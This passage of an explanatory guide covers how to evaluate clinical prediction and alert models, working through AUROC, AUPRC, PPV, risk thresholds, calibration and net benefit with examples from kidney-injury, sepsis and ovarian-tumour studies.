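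| Unit | AUROC | AUPRC | AUROC in Epic's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Prediction (48-hour horizon at Mass General Brigham) | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.85 |

The AUROC is almost the same per admission and per prediction, but the AUPRC is less than half as high per prediction. This doesn't mean that the model ranks predictions much worse than admissions, because the AUPRC for random guessing depends on how common the outcome is. Stage 1 AKI occurred in 24.5% of the stays, so guessing would score about 0.245 per admission, and the model's 0.49 is twice that. The share of hourly predictions followed by AKI within 48 hours must have been much lower, for the same reason as in the 2019 *Nature* paper. If it was 5%, the model's 0.19 would be nearly four times the score for guessing.

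The unit also matters when comparing the hospital's results with the company's. The AUROC fell by 0.04 per admission (from 0.81 to 0.77) and by 0.09 per prediction (from 0.85 to 0.76). A reader who didn't notice the two units could make a meaningless comparison between 0.85 and 0.77, or between 0.81 and 0.76.

HealthITAnalytics also reports a PPV of 88%, with a median warning of 21.6 hours before stage 1 AKI. It gives neither the threshold nor the unit, so the 88% could be a share of alerts or of flagged admissions. The AUPRC limits how high the sensitivity could be at that threshold, because it is in effect the average PPV across all levels of sensitivity. If the 88% is a share of alerts, the AUPRC of 0.19 for predictions means that the sensitivity was at most about 27%. If it is a share of flagged admissions, the AUPRC of 0.49 for admissions means that the sensitivity was at most about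 57%. So if the 88% uses the same definition of the event as one of these AUPRCs, the model misses at least four cases in ten at that threshold, and perhaps many more.

This may explain an apparent contradiction. A PPV of 88% means about seven correct alerts for every false one, yet the hospital group Mass General Brigham warns in its announcement, *Commercial AI Tool Moderately Successful at Predicting Hospitalization-Related Kidney Injury*, that using the model may lead to high false-positive rates. Both can be true if the warning concerns a lower threshold that catches more patients. A hospital manager who saw only the 88% would expect a far more accurate system than the one Dutta and colleagues described.

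### One test per patient or continuous monitoring

Researchers often evaluate a model once per patient, even when it is meant to run throughout a hospital stay. Lichtner, of the university hospital in Greifswald, Germany, describes three common strategies in sepsis research: taking one prediction at a fixed time before onset, taking the highest score of the stay, or assessing all the predictions over time. To take a prediction 48 hours before onset, researchers have to know when onset occurred, which nobody on the ward can know at the time. The highest score may come after onset unless researchers exclude that period.

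Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, compared a single test with simulated monitoring. They used 157,323 admissions from two South Korean hospitals and a database of intensive care patients in Boston. The simulation made a prediction every 12 hours from 72 hours before acute kidney injury (AKI) until its onset, and at corresponding times for patients without AKI. They measured alert burden by the number needed to evaluate, which is one divided by the positive predictive value (PPV). With a PPV of 33%, staff must evaluate three alerts to find one true case.

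Two of the neural networks performed very differently. The Masked CNN detects patterns in hourly data, while the ITE-Transformer takes the record as a list of timestamped measurements.

| Result | Masked CNN | ITE-Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC in a single test at the first Korean hospital | 0.961 | 0.924 |
| Patients without AKI whom the model flagged in the simulation | More than 98.6% | 7.1% to 7.6% |
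| Number needed to evaluate in the simulation, across the three sites | 17.6 to 564 | 1.5 to 2.4 |

The network with the best AUROC was thus useless as an alarm, at least at the threshold of 0.5 that Lee and colleagues used for this comparison. Other work also suggests that AUROC is a poor guide to alert burden. *SepsisLens* (2026) reports that ranking measures did not determine how models traded missed events against false alarms once the researchers set a threshold. A sepsis case study in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) found that an algorithm with a higher AUROC can do less good when staff can respond to only a limited number of alerts.

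But it is much less clear that the ITE-Transformer is the better model. A score of 0.5 need not mean a 50% risk, and each network also had a threshold chosen on the development data (0.622 for the Masked CNN and 0.789 for the ITE-Transformer). In the single tests at those thresholds, the Masked CNN had a PPV of 61.0% at the first hospital, against 39.6% for the ITE-Transformer. That is 1.6 alerts to evaluate per true case for the Masked CNN and 2.5 for the ITE-Transformer, the opposite ranking. The Masked CNN also had the higher PPV in Boston, but the lower PPV at the other Korean hospital.

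Needing 564 evaluations per case found is far worse than picking patients at random. If staff evaluated everyone, they would find one case for about every 9 patients in the Korean hospitals and every 21 in the Boston data. The gap suggests that the model's scores behaved quite differently in the simulation, and not just that its threshold was a little low.

The simulation may also overstate the performance of both networks. It scored patients with AKI only in the 72 hours before onset, so it left out earlier alerts and alerts after onset. Mistimed alerts for patients who did develop AKI made up about half the false alerts in the 2019 *Nature* paper. The number needed to evaluate would therefore probably be higher on a ward than the simulation's 1.5 to 2.4.

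#### A horizon of zero hours

The AUROCs of 0.961 and 0.924 come from models with a prediction horizon of zero hours, which Lee and colleagues call "diagnostic". They trained these models on data up to the moment AKI began. The inputs included 42 laboratory values and, in general, every variable the hospitals routinely collected. If creatinine was among them, as seems likely, a model could score well partly by detecting the rise that defines AKI. These AUROCs measure how well the models recognise AKI as it starts, so they can't be compared with the 0.921 that the 2019 model achieved for AKI within the next 48 hours.

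A model trained this way can still give early warnings. When Lee and colleagues ran the zero-hour ITE-Transformer on data from 72 hours before onset, its AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.81 at the three sites, and it rose to between 0.95 and 0.98 at onset. They call this steady rise "clinical faithfulness" and treat it as a sign that a model is suitable for monitoring. Some models trained for longer horizons were less steady, including one whose AUROC varied between 0.498 and 0.851. But almost any model that uses kidney test results should improve as the results become abnormal, so the rise is weak evidence that a model can give early warnings. The AUROC 48 or 72 hours before onset is better evidence.

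At a threshold of 0.79, this model's median lead times were 73 to 93 hours. Lee and colleagues estimate that serious kidney damage starts about 48 hours before diagnosis, so many of the first alerts came before the damage they were supposed to detect. Some of these early alerts may reflect a real risk, while others may have been false alarms in patients who happened to develop AKI days later.

#### A rule that applied only to patients with AKI

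Lee and colleagues required at least 12 hours of observation for every patient, and at least 72 hours of data before the event for patients with AKI, so that the simulation would have enough data to run on. The 72-hour requirement excluded everyone whose AKI began in the first three days, a large group in intensive care. Only 4.9% of the remaining Boston patients had AKI, although more than half of intensive care patients normally develop it.

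The rule also made the two groups differ in length of stay, apart from any effect of kidney injury. The Boston patients had a median stay of 1.6 days, and three quarters stayed no longer than 2.5 days. Every patient with AKI had at least three days of data, so none can have been among those three quarters. Ranking the patients by length of stay alone would place every patient with AKI above about 79% of the others, giving an AUROC of at least 0.79.

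The networks were not given a patient's eventual length of stay, but their inputs reflected how much data had already built up. The zero-hour networks had AUROCs of 0.956 to 0.963 in Boston, higher than the 0.818 to 0.912 they had at the second Korean hospital, where stays were longer. This pattern would be expected if the amount of data revealed the outcome, though the Boston patients were also sicker and may have had clearer warning signs. The researchers could have ruled out the effect of data quantity by applying one rule to every patient, for example by including all patients who were still in hospital without AKI at hour 72 and predicting what happened next.

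### Sentences for the methods section

Authors should settle these rules before they see the test results. For a model that scores patients every 12 hours, the methods section could read:

> The model scored every adult inpatient every 12 hours, from hour 12 of the stay until the first AKI, discharge or death. We excluded patients who had AKI or were receiving dialysis before hour 12. The same rules applied to patients who later developed AKI and those who did not. An alert was correct if AKI of any KDIGO stage, by the creatinine criteria, began at least 6 hours and at most 48 hours later. We counted all other alerts as false, including those that came too early or too late and those where the patient went home without AKI less than 48 hours after the alert. After each alert, the software sent no more alerts about that patient for 24 hours. We counted every alert that staff would have seen,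 so one episode of AKI could have two correct alerts. We report PPV per alert and per admission, and sensitivity per admission. We counted an admission with AKI as detected if it had at least one correct alert. If it had only mistimed alerts, we counted it as both a missed case and a false alarm. We measured lead time from the first correct alert to the start of AKI. We report the median lead time and the share of detected patients who had less than 12 hours' warning.

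## Reporting sensitivity, PPV and calibration at a clinical threshold

Researchers can't count correct alerts until someone decides how high a patient's estimated risk must be for the software to send one. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) shows how this choice affects the sensitivity and PPV of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant. Raising the threshold from 6% to 50% lowered sensitivity from 98% to 76% and raised PPV from 64% to 85%.

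### Working out a threshold from the harms

Surgeons can use ADNEX to choose between advanced surgery, which is meant for cancer, and a more conservative operation. Suppose a woman's risk of cancer is *p*. Advanced surgery brings a benefit *B* if she has cancer and does harm *C* if she doesn't, so on average it is worthwhile if *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*. The threshold *t* is the risk at which the two are equal:

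*t* = *C* / (*C* + *B*)

Wynants and colleagues put rough numbers into this formula. They estimate that 95% of women with a missed cancer die or become severely ill, compared with 15% of women whose cancer the model finds, so finding a cancer lowers this risk by 80 percentage points. Needless surgery causes severe complications in 5% of women with a benign tumour. The threshold is therefore 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%.

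Experts more often recommend 10% for ADNEX. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of their 2025 guidance, explains that using this threshold means accepting up to nine false positives per true positive. That ratio applies to women whose risk is exactly 10%. Most women above the threshold have a higher risk, so the ratio across all of them should be much lower. In a test of ADNEX on 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer, the 10% threshold produced 414 true positives and 164 false positives, or about 0.4 false positives per true positive.

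In discussions, clinicians in several countries suggested thresholds ranging from 5%, which means accepting 19 false positives per true positive, to 40%, which means accepting 1.5. Such a wide range is reasonable because the harms vary. Wynants and colleagues point out that where specialists have long waiting lists, false positives do extra harm by delaying care for patients who need it. A study should therefore report its results at one main threshold and at both ends of the range that clinicians consider reasonable.

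For an acute kidney injury (AKI) alert, the benefit of a true positive is smaller than the harm of the injury, because care prevents only some injuries. Suppose doctors judge an episode of AKI to be 60 times as bad as a needless assessment, and preventive care averts one episode in three, roughly as in the BigpAK-2 trial. If a needless assessment counts as one unit of harm, a correct alert prevents 20 units on average but adds one unit for the assessment, so its net benefit is 19. The threshold is then 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%. A team that assumed every correct alert would prevent an injury would calculate a net benefit of 59 and a threshold of 1.7%, and staff would get many alerts that did more harm than good.

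### Why the test data should not set the threshold

Many researchers instead choose the threshold that maximises a statistic in their own data, such as the popular Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Maximising this index treats sensitivity and specificity as equally important, which Van Calster and colleagues say is almost never right in medicine. Others minimise the total number of errors, regardless of how harmful each kind is.

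In the data Wynants and colleagues used, ADNEX made the fewest errors at a threshold of 31%. The table applies their published sensitivities, specificities and harms to 1,000 women, of whom 410 have cancer, the same share as in their data.

| Threshold | Missed cancers | False positives | Total errors | Deaths and severe illnesses due to the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 8 | 230 | 238 | 18 |
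| 10% | 12 | 177 | 189 | 19 |
| 31% | 49 | 89 | 138 | 44 |

The 31% threshold produces 100 fewer errors than the 6% threshold but more than twice as much serious harm. Rounding 6% up to 10% makes almost no difference here. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* warns that memorable cutoffs can expose patients to extra risk. That is true in principle, but a team can check whether the rounding matters by doing this calculation.

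A cutoff chosen from the data also depends on chance, since another sample from the same hospital would give a different one. A team that has to tune a cutoff should therefore do it on data from patients outside the test set.

In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) compared five rules for choosing a threshold, using artificial data. They chose the thresholds on 2,000 cases and applied them unchanged to another 2,000, weighting a false negative 20 times as heavily as a false positive. The threshold that maximised F1, a score that combines sensitivity and PPV, gave the highest weighted error, at 474 units per 1,000 cases. The Youden threshold gave 308. The threshold with the lowest weighted error on the first 2,000 cases gave 280 on the second, slightly more than the 274 from a rule that required a sensitivity of at least 95%.

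The cutoff with the least total harm on the first set was a score of 0.35. With the same harm weights, the formula for *t* gives 1 / (1 + 20), or about 5%. The gap between the two is so large that the scores can't have been accurate probabilities. A threshold based on harms works only if a score of 5% means a risk of 5%, so a team using one has to check the model's calibration first.

Before anyone sees the test results, the protocol should state the threshold, the harms considered in choosing it, and who judged those harms. This is more than the guideline items on thresholds require, but it takes only a few sentences.

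### From sensitivity and specificity to PPV

If a study gives the sensitivity and specificity at its threshold, a reader can calculate the PPV for any prevalence:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The numerator is the share of all patients who get a true alert, and the denominator is the share who get any alert. Baygin and colleagues use a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% as an example. The table shows the results for 10,000 patients.

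| Prevalence | Patients with the event | True alerts | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,000 | 500 | 89% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 800 | 900 | 47% |
| 1% | 100 | 80 | 990 | 7.5% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8 | 999 | 0.8% |

PPV is easier to calculate with odds. An alert multiplies the odds of the event by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8 in this example. At a prevalence of 10%, an alert raises the odds from 1:9 to 8:9, so 8 of every 17 alerts are correct. At a prevalence of 1%, it raises the odds from 1:99 to 8:99, so 8 of every 107 alerts are correct.

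The formula is exact for the patients in the study. For another group, it is correct only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and they may not. In the data of Wynants and colleagues, where 41% of the women had cancer, ADNEX had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 70% at the 10% threshold. For the group of 894 women, 49% of whom had cancer, the formula predicts a PPV of 75%, but the actual PPV was 72% because specificity was only 64%. This error is small, and chance may explain part of it. It could be much larger if a team tested a model on obviously healthy volunteers and then used the formula to predict its PPV for sick patients on a ward.

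### Counts and confidence intervals

The four counts are the most useful figures in a results section. For ADNEX at the 10% threshold, they are 414 true positives, 164 false positives, 20 false negatives and 296 true negatives. Readers can use them to calculate every percentage, check the paper's arithmetic and work out confidence intervals if the paper omits them.

Authors often leave out confidence intervals. The review *Artificial intelligence for predicting paediatric acute kidney injury* found nine studies that reported PPV, but only one group of patients for which the PPV had a confidence interval. Six studies reported specificity, none with an interval. The reviewers could not combine the results in a meta-analysis, because a meta-analysis gives more weight to more precise results and they did not know how precise these were.

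A simple method for the interval is to take the percentage plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, but this breaks down near 100%. If a model is right in 38 of 40 cases, the simple method gives a range from 88% to 102%. The Wilson method always stays between 0% and 100%. For an observed proportion *p* in *n* cases, with *z* = 1.96, the limits are:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

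For 38 of 40, this gives an interval from 84% to 99%. For 3,800 of 4,000, the percentage is the same but the interval is narrower, from 94% to 96%. In the imaginary hospital where 60 of 150 alerts were correct, the PPV of 40% has an interval from 33% to 48%.

These formulas assume that cases are independent, but repeated predictions about the same patient are not. Baygin and colleagues give an example with 700 measurements from ten people, in which 85.7% of the classifications were correct. The 95% interval would be 83% to 88% if the measurements were independent, but it was 68% to 92% after accounting for which measurements came from the same person. Three people supplied most of the data and the model happened to do well on them, so the average of the ten people's individual accuracies was lower, at 69%.

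The wider interval comes from a cluster bootstrap, which works as follows for a hospital study:

1. Draw patients at random from the test set, putting each one back after drawing, until the sample has as many patients as the original.
2. Include all the predictions for each patient drawn. A patient drawn twice counts twice.
3. Calculate the PPV, or whatever the measure is, in this sample.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

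The method needs a fair number of patients. With only ten, the interval itself is unreliable, as Baygin and colleagues acknowledge.

Correlation between alerts about the same patient can make the PPV much less certain. Suppose a model raises 300 alerts, five for each of 60 patients, and 100 are correct, giving a PPV of 33%. If the alerts were independent, the interval would be 28% to 39%. If the correlation between two alerts about the same patient is 0.5, the 300 alerts carry about as much information as 300 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or 100, independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 25% to 43%. A hospital that planned its staffing on the narrower interval could easily face more false alerts than it expected.

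### Checking the probabilities

The simplest check of calibration compares the number of events with the number the model predicted, which is the sum of its estimates. Among the 894 women, the ADNEX estimates added up to about 353 cancers, but 434 women had cancer. The ratio of observed to expected events (the O:E ratio) was therefore 1.23 (interval 1.17 to 1.29), which means the model's estimates were too low on average.

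Two other measures come from fitting a small regression model to the test data. It uses log odds, the natural logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*):

log odds of the event = *a* + *b* × log odds of the estimate

The calibration slope is *b*. If it is below 1, the estimates are too extreme, a common result of overfitting. With *a* = 0 and a slope of 0.5, patients with an estimate of 90% have a true risk of 75%, and patients with an estimate of 10% have a true risk of 25%. If the slope is above 1, the estimates are too close to the average.

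The calibration intercept is the value of *a* in a second fit that keeps *b* fixed at 1. It should be zero, and a positive value means that the estimated risks are too low on average. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, which is close to ideal, but an intercept of 0.81. The true odds were therefore about 2.2 times the estimated odds, so a woman with an estimated risk of 10% had a true risk of roughly 20%. Surgeons who meant to operate at a risk of 10% would unknowingly have operated at roughly 20%, which is still within the 5% to 40% range.

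The calibration slope also affects which patients a model flags. Baygin and colleagues made three versions of the same artificial model, with slopes of 2.08, 1.04 and 0.52. All three ranked the patients in the same order, so they had the same AUROC of 0.825. They also had the same accuracy at a threshold of 50%. At a threshold of 10%, however, the overconfident version (slope 0.52) would flag only patients with a true risk above 25%, while the underconfident version (slope 2.08) would flag everyone with a true risk above about 1.2%.

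The O:E ratio, the intercept and the slope can all hide errors that cancel out. Suppose 100 patients have an estimated risk of 10%, another 100 have an estimated risk of 30%, and 20 patients in each group have the event. The estimates add up to 40 expected events and 40 occurred, so the O:E ratio is 1, even though the model underestimated risk in the first group and overestimated it in the second. A calibration plot shows these errors by plotting observed frequency against estimated risk. A perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. In the ADNEX plot, nearly the whole curve is above the diagonal, so the model underestimated risk at almost every level.

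One way to draw the calibration plot is to divide the patients into, say, ten groups by estimated risk and plot a point for each group, but the picture then depends on where the groups begin and end. Van Calster and colleagues prefer a smooth curve with a confidence band. They also call the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which gives a *p*-value for calibration, outdated. The test can miss serious errors in a small study and flag trivial ones in a very large study. A simulation in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) supports the first criticism. The simulated patients' true risks were known, and when a model's estimates were off by one percentage point on average, the test detected the problem only about 35% of the time.

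The simulation also suggests that authors shouldn't assume their model is well calibrated just because they had plenty of training data. A training set of 3,000 patients with 90 events (3%) is a respectable size for a medical study, but at that size three of the better methods gave accurate risks in only 35% to 50% of the samples. Ebrahim's standard was fairly strict, since the calibration slope had to be within 0.1 of its ideal value, and a model that narrowly failed it might still be useful.

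A team can correct many calibration errors by fitting the regression above and using it to adjust the estimates. Van Calster and colleagues did this for ADNEX, after which the intercept was 0 and the slope was 1. They fitted and checked the correction on the same 894 women, which guaranteed this perfect result, so it is not evidence that the correction works in new patients. A correction also needs enough data. In Ebrahim's simulation, recalibrating on 100 patients worsened the estimates of models trained on 500 patients. Researchers should report the calibration before and after any correction, and say which patients they used for it.

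### Net benefit compared with alerting nobody or everybody

Net benefit combines the counts at a threshold with the harms that led to the threshold:

Net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, and *n* is the number of patients. Alerting nobody has a net benefit of zero.

Suppose a model raises two false alerts for every true one, the ratio in the 2019 AKI paper. FP is then 2 × TP, and the net benefit is TP/*n* × [1 − 2*t*/(1 − *t*)]. This is positive only if 2*t* is less than 1 − *t*, so *t* must be below one third. The alerts are therefore worth having for a doctor who would assess a patient at a risk of 10%, but not for one who would act only at 50%. *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None* (Hoessly, 2026) gives the general rule that a model has a higher net benefit than alerting nobody exactly when its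 PPV is higher than *t*.

A positive net benefit is a low bar, because if doctors would act at a very low risk, alerting everybody also has one and needs no model. Comparing the model with alerting everybody shows whether it is better to leave some patients out. The table uses the imaginary hospital again, with 1,000 patients, 60 true alerts, 90 false alerts and 40 missed cases. The alerts stay the same while the doctors' threshold changes.

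| Risk at which doctors would act | Model | Alert everybody | Alert nobody | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.057 | 0.072 | 0 | Everybody |
| 10% | 0.050 | 0 | 0 | Model |
| 30% | 0.021 | −0.286 | 0 | Model |
| 50% | −0.030 | −0.800 | 0 | Nobody |

At a threshold of 3%, the model does worse than alerting for every patient because 40 of the 850 patients it does not flag (4.7%) develop AKI. A doctor who would act at 3% would want to assess these patients too. Hoessly shows that a model is better than alerting for every patient exactly when the event rate among the unflagged patients is below *t*. The alerts in this hospital are therefore worth having if the doctors' threshold is between 4.7% and 40%. Readers can calculate this range for any study that reports the negative predictive value and the PPV, since the lower limit is 100% minus the negative predictive value and the upper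 limit is the PPV.

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold. Unlike in the table, researchers recount the true and false positives at each threshold, because a lower threshold flags more people. The plot should cover only the thresholds that doctors consider reasonable. ADNEX had a higher net benefit than both alternatives at every threshold from 5% to 40%. At 10%, its net benefit was 0.443, and the counts give 0.428 for advanced surgery on everybody. The difference of about 0.014 is equivalent to avoiding 130 needless advanced operations per 1,000 women without missing any more cancers.

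*Robust and Explainable Bicuspid Aortic Valve Diagnosis Using Stacked Ensembles on Echocardiography* (2026) reports a decision curve for a model for detecting a common heart valve defect on ultrasound. The model did better than treating nobody at every threshold examined, but slightly worse than treating everybody at thresholds below about 23%. If the next step after a positive result were a harmless second scan, many doctors would accept a threshold well below 23%, and the model would not help them. Comparing the model only with treating nobody would have hidden this.

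A poorly calibrated model that overestimates risk flags people whose risk is below the threshold, and at high thresholds it may do worse than alerting nobody. One that underestimates risk misses people who needed attention, and at low thresholds it may do worse than alerting everybody.

Net benefit can change very little even when a model's alerts change a lot, as happened when ADNEX was recalibrated. At the 10% threshold, recalibration raised the number of cancers found from 414 to 427 and the number of false positives from 164 to 269. That is 13 more cancers for 105 more needless operations, or about eight operations per extra cancer. Using a 10% threshold means accepting up to nine, so net benefit rose, but only from 0.443 to 0.444.

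Net benefit is also meaningless if the threshold is not tied to a real decision. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts death in neurological intensive care. The model had a higher net benefit than both alternatives across the thresholds tested, yet nearly 70% of the patients it classified as high-risk survived. That might be acceptable if doctors responded by watching these patients more closely, but a threshold near 30% would be indefensible if they responded by withdrawing life support. The study sensibly states that its threshold is descriptive and should not be used to limit treatment.

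Statisticians disagree about whether net benefit needs a confidence interval. Van Calster and colleagues make an exception for it, arguing that a doctor who must choose now should take the option with the highest expected benefit, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. Hoessly recommends showing the uncertainty. The exception makes sense for a doctor who can't wait, but most readers of a study can ask for more data before buying the model. They need to know whether a difference of 0.014 could easily be zero, so it seems better to include the interval.

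### The dispute over AUROC, AUPRC and F1

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the published version of the guidance by Van Calster and colleagues, assesses 32 measures on two criteria. A measure should be "proper", meaning that a model with incorrect probabilities won't score better, on average, than one with the true probabilities. It should also either describe statistical performance alone or correctly account for the harms of errors. Seventeen measures meet both criteria, 14 meet one, and only F1 meets neither.

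The guidance calls for a plot of the estimated risks for patients with and without the event, in addition to the AUROC, a calibration plot and net benefit. For ADNEX, most women with benign tumours had estimated risks close to zero, while the estimates for women with cancer ranged from moderate to high. This kind of plot also shows how many patients have estimates close to the threshold, where a small error would change the decision.

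#### F1

F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where FN is the number of missed cases. It is popular because it combines sensitivity and PPV in one number and doesn't count the many healthy patients the model correctly classifies as negative.

The evidence against F1 is strong. Its formula ignores the harm each error causes, so a missed cancer counts as much as a needless operation. F1 also depends on which outcome the authors call positive. In an example by Baygin and colleagues, swapping the two labels raised F1 from 0.73 to 0.98 without changing the predictions. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, its F1 at the 10% threshold fell from 0.82 to 0.76, although its probabilities became more accurate and its net benefit rose slightly. A team that selected models by F1 would have kept the less accurate probabilities. F1 is calculated from sensitivity and PPV, so authors who report both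 can omit it without losing information.

#### AUPRC

Researchers are more divided over AUPRC. Van Calster and colleagues call it inadvisable because it ignores true negatives, depends on the prevalence and has no clear interpretation, but many researchers who study rare events prefer it to AUROC. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argue that ROC plots can mislead when events are rare, because people misread specificity. At a prevalence of 1%, a seemingly excellent specificity of 95% means about five false alerts per 100 patients and at most one true alert.

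Another good argument for AUPRC is that a team can raise its AUROC by including people whom no doctor would worry about. Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.80 in a hospital with 100 AKI patients and 900 others. The researchers then add 1,000 healthy people who came in for minor day surgery, all of whom get lower scores than any AKI patient. The AUROC rises to 0.91, although no alert on the wards has changed. The AUPRC stays the same, because the new people all rank below the last true case. Testing the model only on patients for whom the hospital would use it avoids this problem, but a reader can't always tell whether the team did so.

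AUPRC has a corresponding weakness, which is that it changes with prevalence. Baygin and colleagues tested one set of scores at two prevalences, keeping the score distributions for cases and non-cases the same. The AUROC was 0.866 both times, but average precision, the usual way of calculating AUPRC, fell from 0.884 at a prevalence of 50% to 0.354 at 1%. The fall reflects a real difference, since a hospital with rarer events would get more false alerts per true one, but it makes the AUPRCs of two hospitals hard to compare. AUPRC also depends on the method of calculation. When the scores took only seven different values, average precision was 0.230 and another common method gave 0.412.

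McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that AUPRC is not generally better than AUROC for rare events. They prove that the two measures weight false positives differently. AUROC weights all false positives equally. AUPRC divides the false positive rate at each threshold by the share of patients the model flags at that threshold, so errors near the top of the ranking count for more.

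For example, if a model ranks ten patients and those in second and sixth place have the event, its AUROC is 0.69 and its average precision is 0.42. A new version of the model might move one of those two patients up one place.

| Change to the ranking | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Second place to first | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Sixth place to fifth | 0.75 | 0.45 |

Which improvement matters more depends on what the hospital plans to do, and the rarity of the event doesn't decide this. If a kidney specialist has time to see only one patient, moving the second patient to the top is more important, and AUPRC is the better guide. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) uses average precision because it describes the highest-ranked patients. If the aim is to miss as few cases as possible, the hospital will set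 a low threshold and flag both top patients anyway, so errors further down matter more. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for this kind of screening.

They also warn that AUPRC can favour groups in which the event is common, since members of those groups tend to have the highest scores. In a simulation with two groups, with prevalences of 5% and 1%, they repeatedly chose the change that most improved the overall AUPRC. The ranking improved much more in the 5% group, and in one version it got worse in the 1% group. The results on four real datasets were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences, and the mathematical proof requires perfect calibration in the group where the event is rarer. These findings are a reason to be careful when choosing between models by AUPRC, but they don't make reporting it harmful.

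McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers that claimed AUPRC was better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only sources that did not make the claim. This suggests that many authors chose AUPRC out of habit, although bad citations don't make the claim false. *Benchmarking Open-Source Pathology Foundation Models for Breast Cancer Biomarker Prediction* is an exception. It gives reasons for making AUPRC a main measure, including that readers can compare the AUPRC with the prevalence.

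On balance, AUROC is the better default for describing how well a model separates patients with the outcome from those without it. AUPRC is a reasonable addition if staff can act on only the highest-ranked patients, as long as the authors also report the prevalence and how they calculated the AUPRC. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which concerns early cancer in the gullet, makes the more important point that neither measure shows how much work the false positives will cause.

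#### Sensitivity and PPV

Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, argue that AUROC (here the same as the C-statistic) is no use to a hospital deciding whether to install an alarm for deteriorating patients. They want at least two measures reported, including sensitivity. Patients deteriorate on about 2% of patient-days, so an alarm with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% would give staff 16 true alerts and 98 false ones in 1,000 patient-days, a PPV of 14%. Staff could not learn this from the AUROC.

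Van Calster and colleagues regard sensitivity and PPV as optional, and want sensitivity reported only with specificity, and PPV only with the negative predictive value. They object that these measures are improper, meaning that a model with wrong probabilities can score better than one with correct probabilities. For example, a model that doubles every patient's estimated risk will flag more people at the same threshold and so may gain sensitivity. This is a good reason not to choose a model by its sensitivity, but the figure is still worth reporting because a ward manager has to plan for the alerts.

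The two sides disagree less than they seem to. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications*, a 2026 framework for predicting lung problems around surgery, recommends AUPRC and predictive values because such problems are rare. It also recommends calibration and decision curves. In two figures and a table, a study of an alert system can report the four items that Van Calster and colleagues recommend, along with the counts, sensitivity and PPV at the chosen threshold.

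### A model results table

The middle column gives the ADNEX results that Van Calster and colleagues published for the 894 women, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The net benefit of treating everybody comes from the counts. The right-hand column lists what a study would need to change or add for an AKI model that scores each patient many times.

| Item | ADNEX | AKI model with repeated predictions |
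|---|---|---|
| Patients and events | 894 women, 434 with cancer (49%) | Numbers of patients, admissions and predictions, and how many of each had the event |
| Threshold | 10%, accepting up to nine false positives per true positive; reasonable range 5% to 40% | Also the share of injuries that doctors expect the alerts to prevent |
| True and false positives | 414 and 164 | Per alert and per admission |
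| False and true negatives | 20 and 296 | Per admission |
| Sensitivity | 95% (93% to 97%) | Per admission |
| Specificity | 64% (60% to 69%) | Per admission |
| PPV | 72% (68% to 75%) | Per alert and per admission, with intervals from resampling patients |
| Negative predictive value | 94% (91% to 96%) | Per admission |
| AUROC | 0.91 (0.89 to 0.93) | Per prediction, with intervals from resampling patients |
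| O:E ratio | 1.23 (1.17 to 1.29) | Per prediction |
| Calibration intercept | 0.81 (0.62 to 1.01) | Per prediction |
| Calibration slope | 0.93 (0.83 to 1.05) | Per prediction |
| Calibration plot | Curve almost entirely above the diagonal, so the estimates were too low | A band that allows for repeated predictions |
| Net benefit at 10% | Model 0.443 (0.411 to 0.475), everybody 0.428, nobody 0 | One decision per patient, for example at a fixed hour of the stay |
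| Risks by outcome | Mostly near zero for benign tumours, moderate to high for cancers | One plot for predictions followed by AKI within the horizon and one for the rest |

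## Describing the false alerts and missed cases

Two models for acute kidney injury (AKI) could each miss 40 cases, but one might miss mostly mild injuries that doctors spotted within hours, while the other might miss patients who went on to need dialysis. In *From Algorithm to Bedside*, Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026) advise doctors to ask what kinds of errors a tool makes and which patients those errors harm. Answering these questions requires someone to read the patients' records.

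### A procedure for reviewing errors

The team should write down its method before it opens the first record. A reasonable one has seven steps:

1. Fix the model version, the threshold and the rules for counting an alert as correct.
2. List every false alert and every missed case in the test data, and publish both totals.
3. Review all of them if there are few. Otherwise, draw a random sample and describe how.
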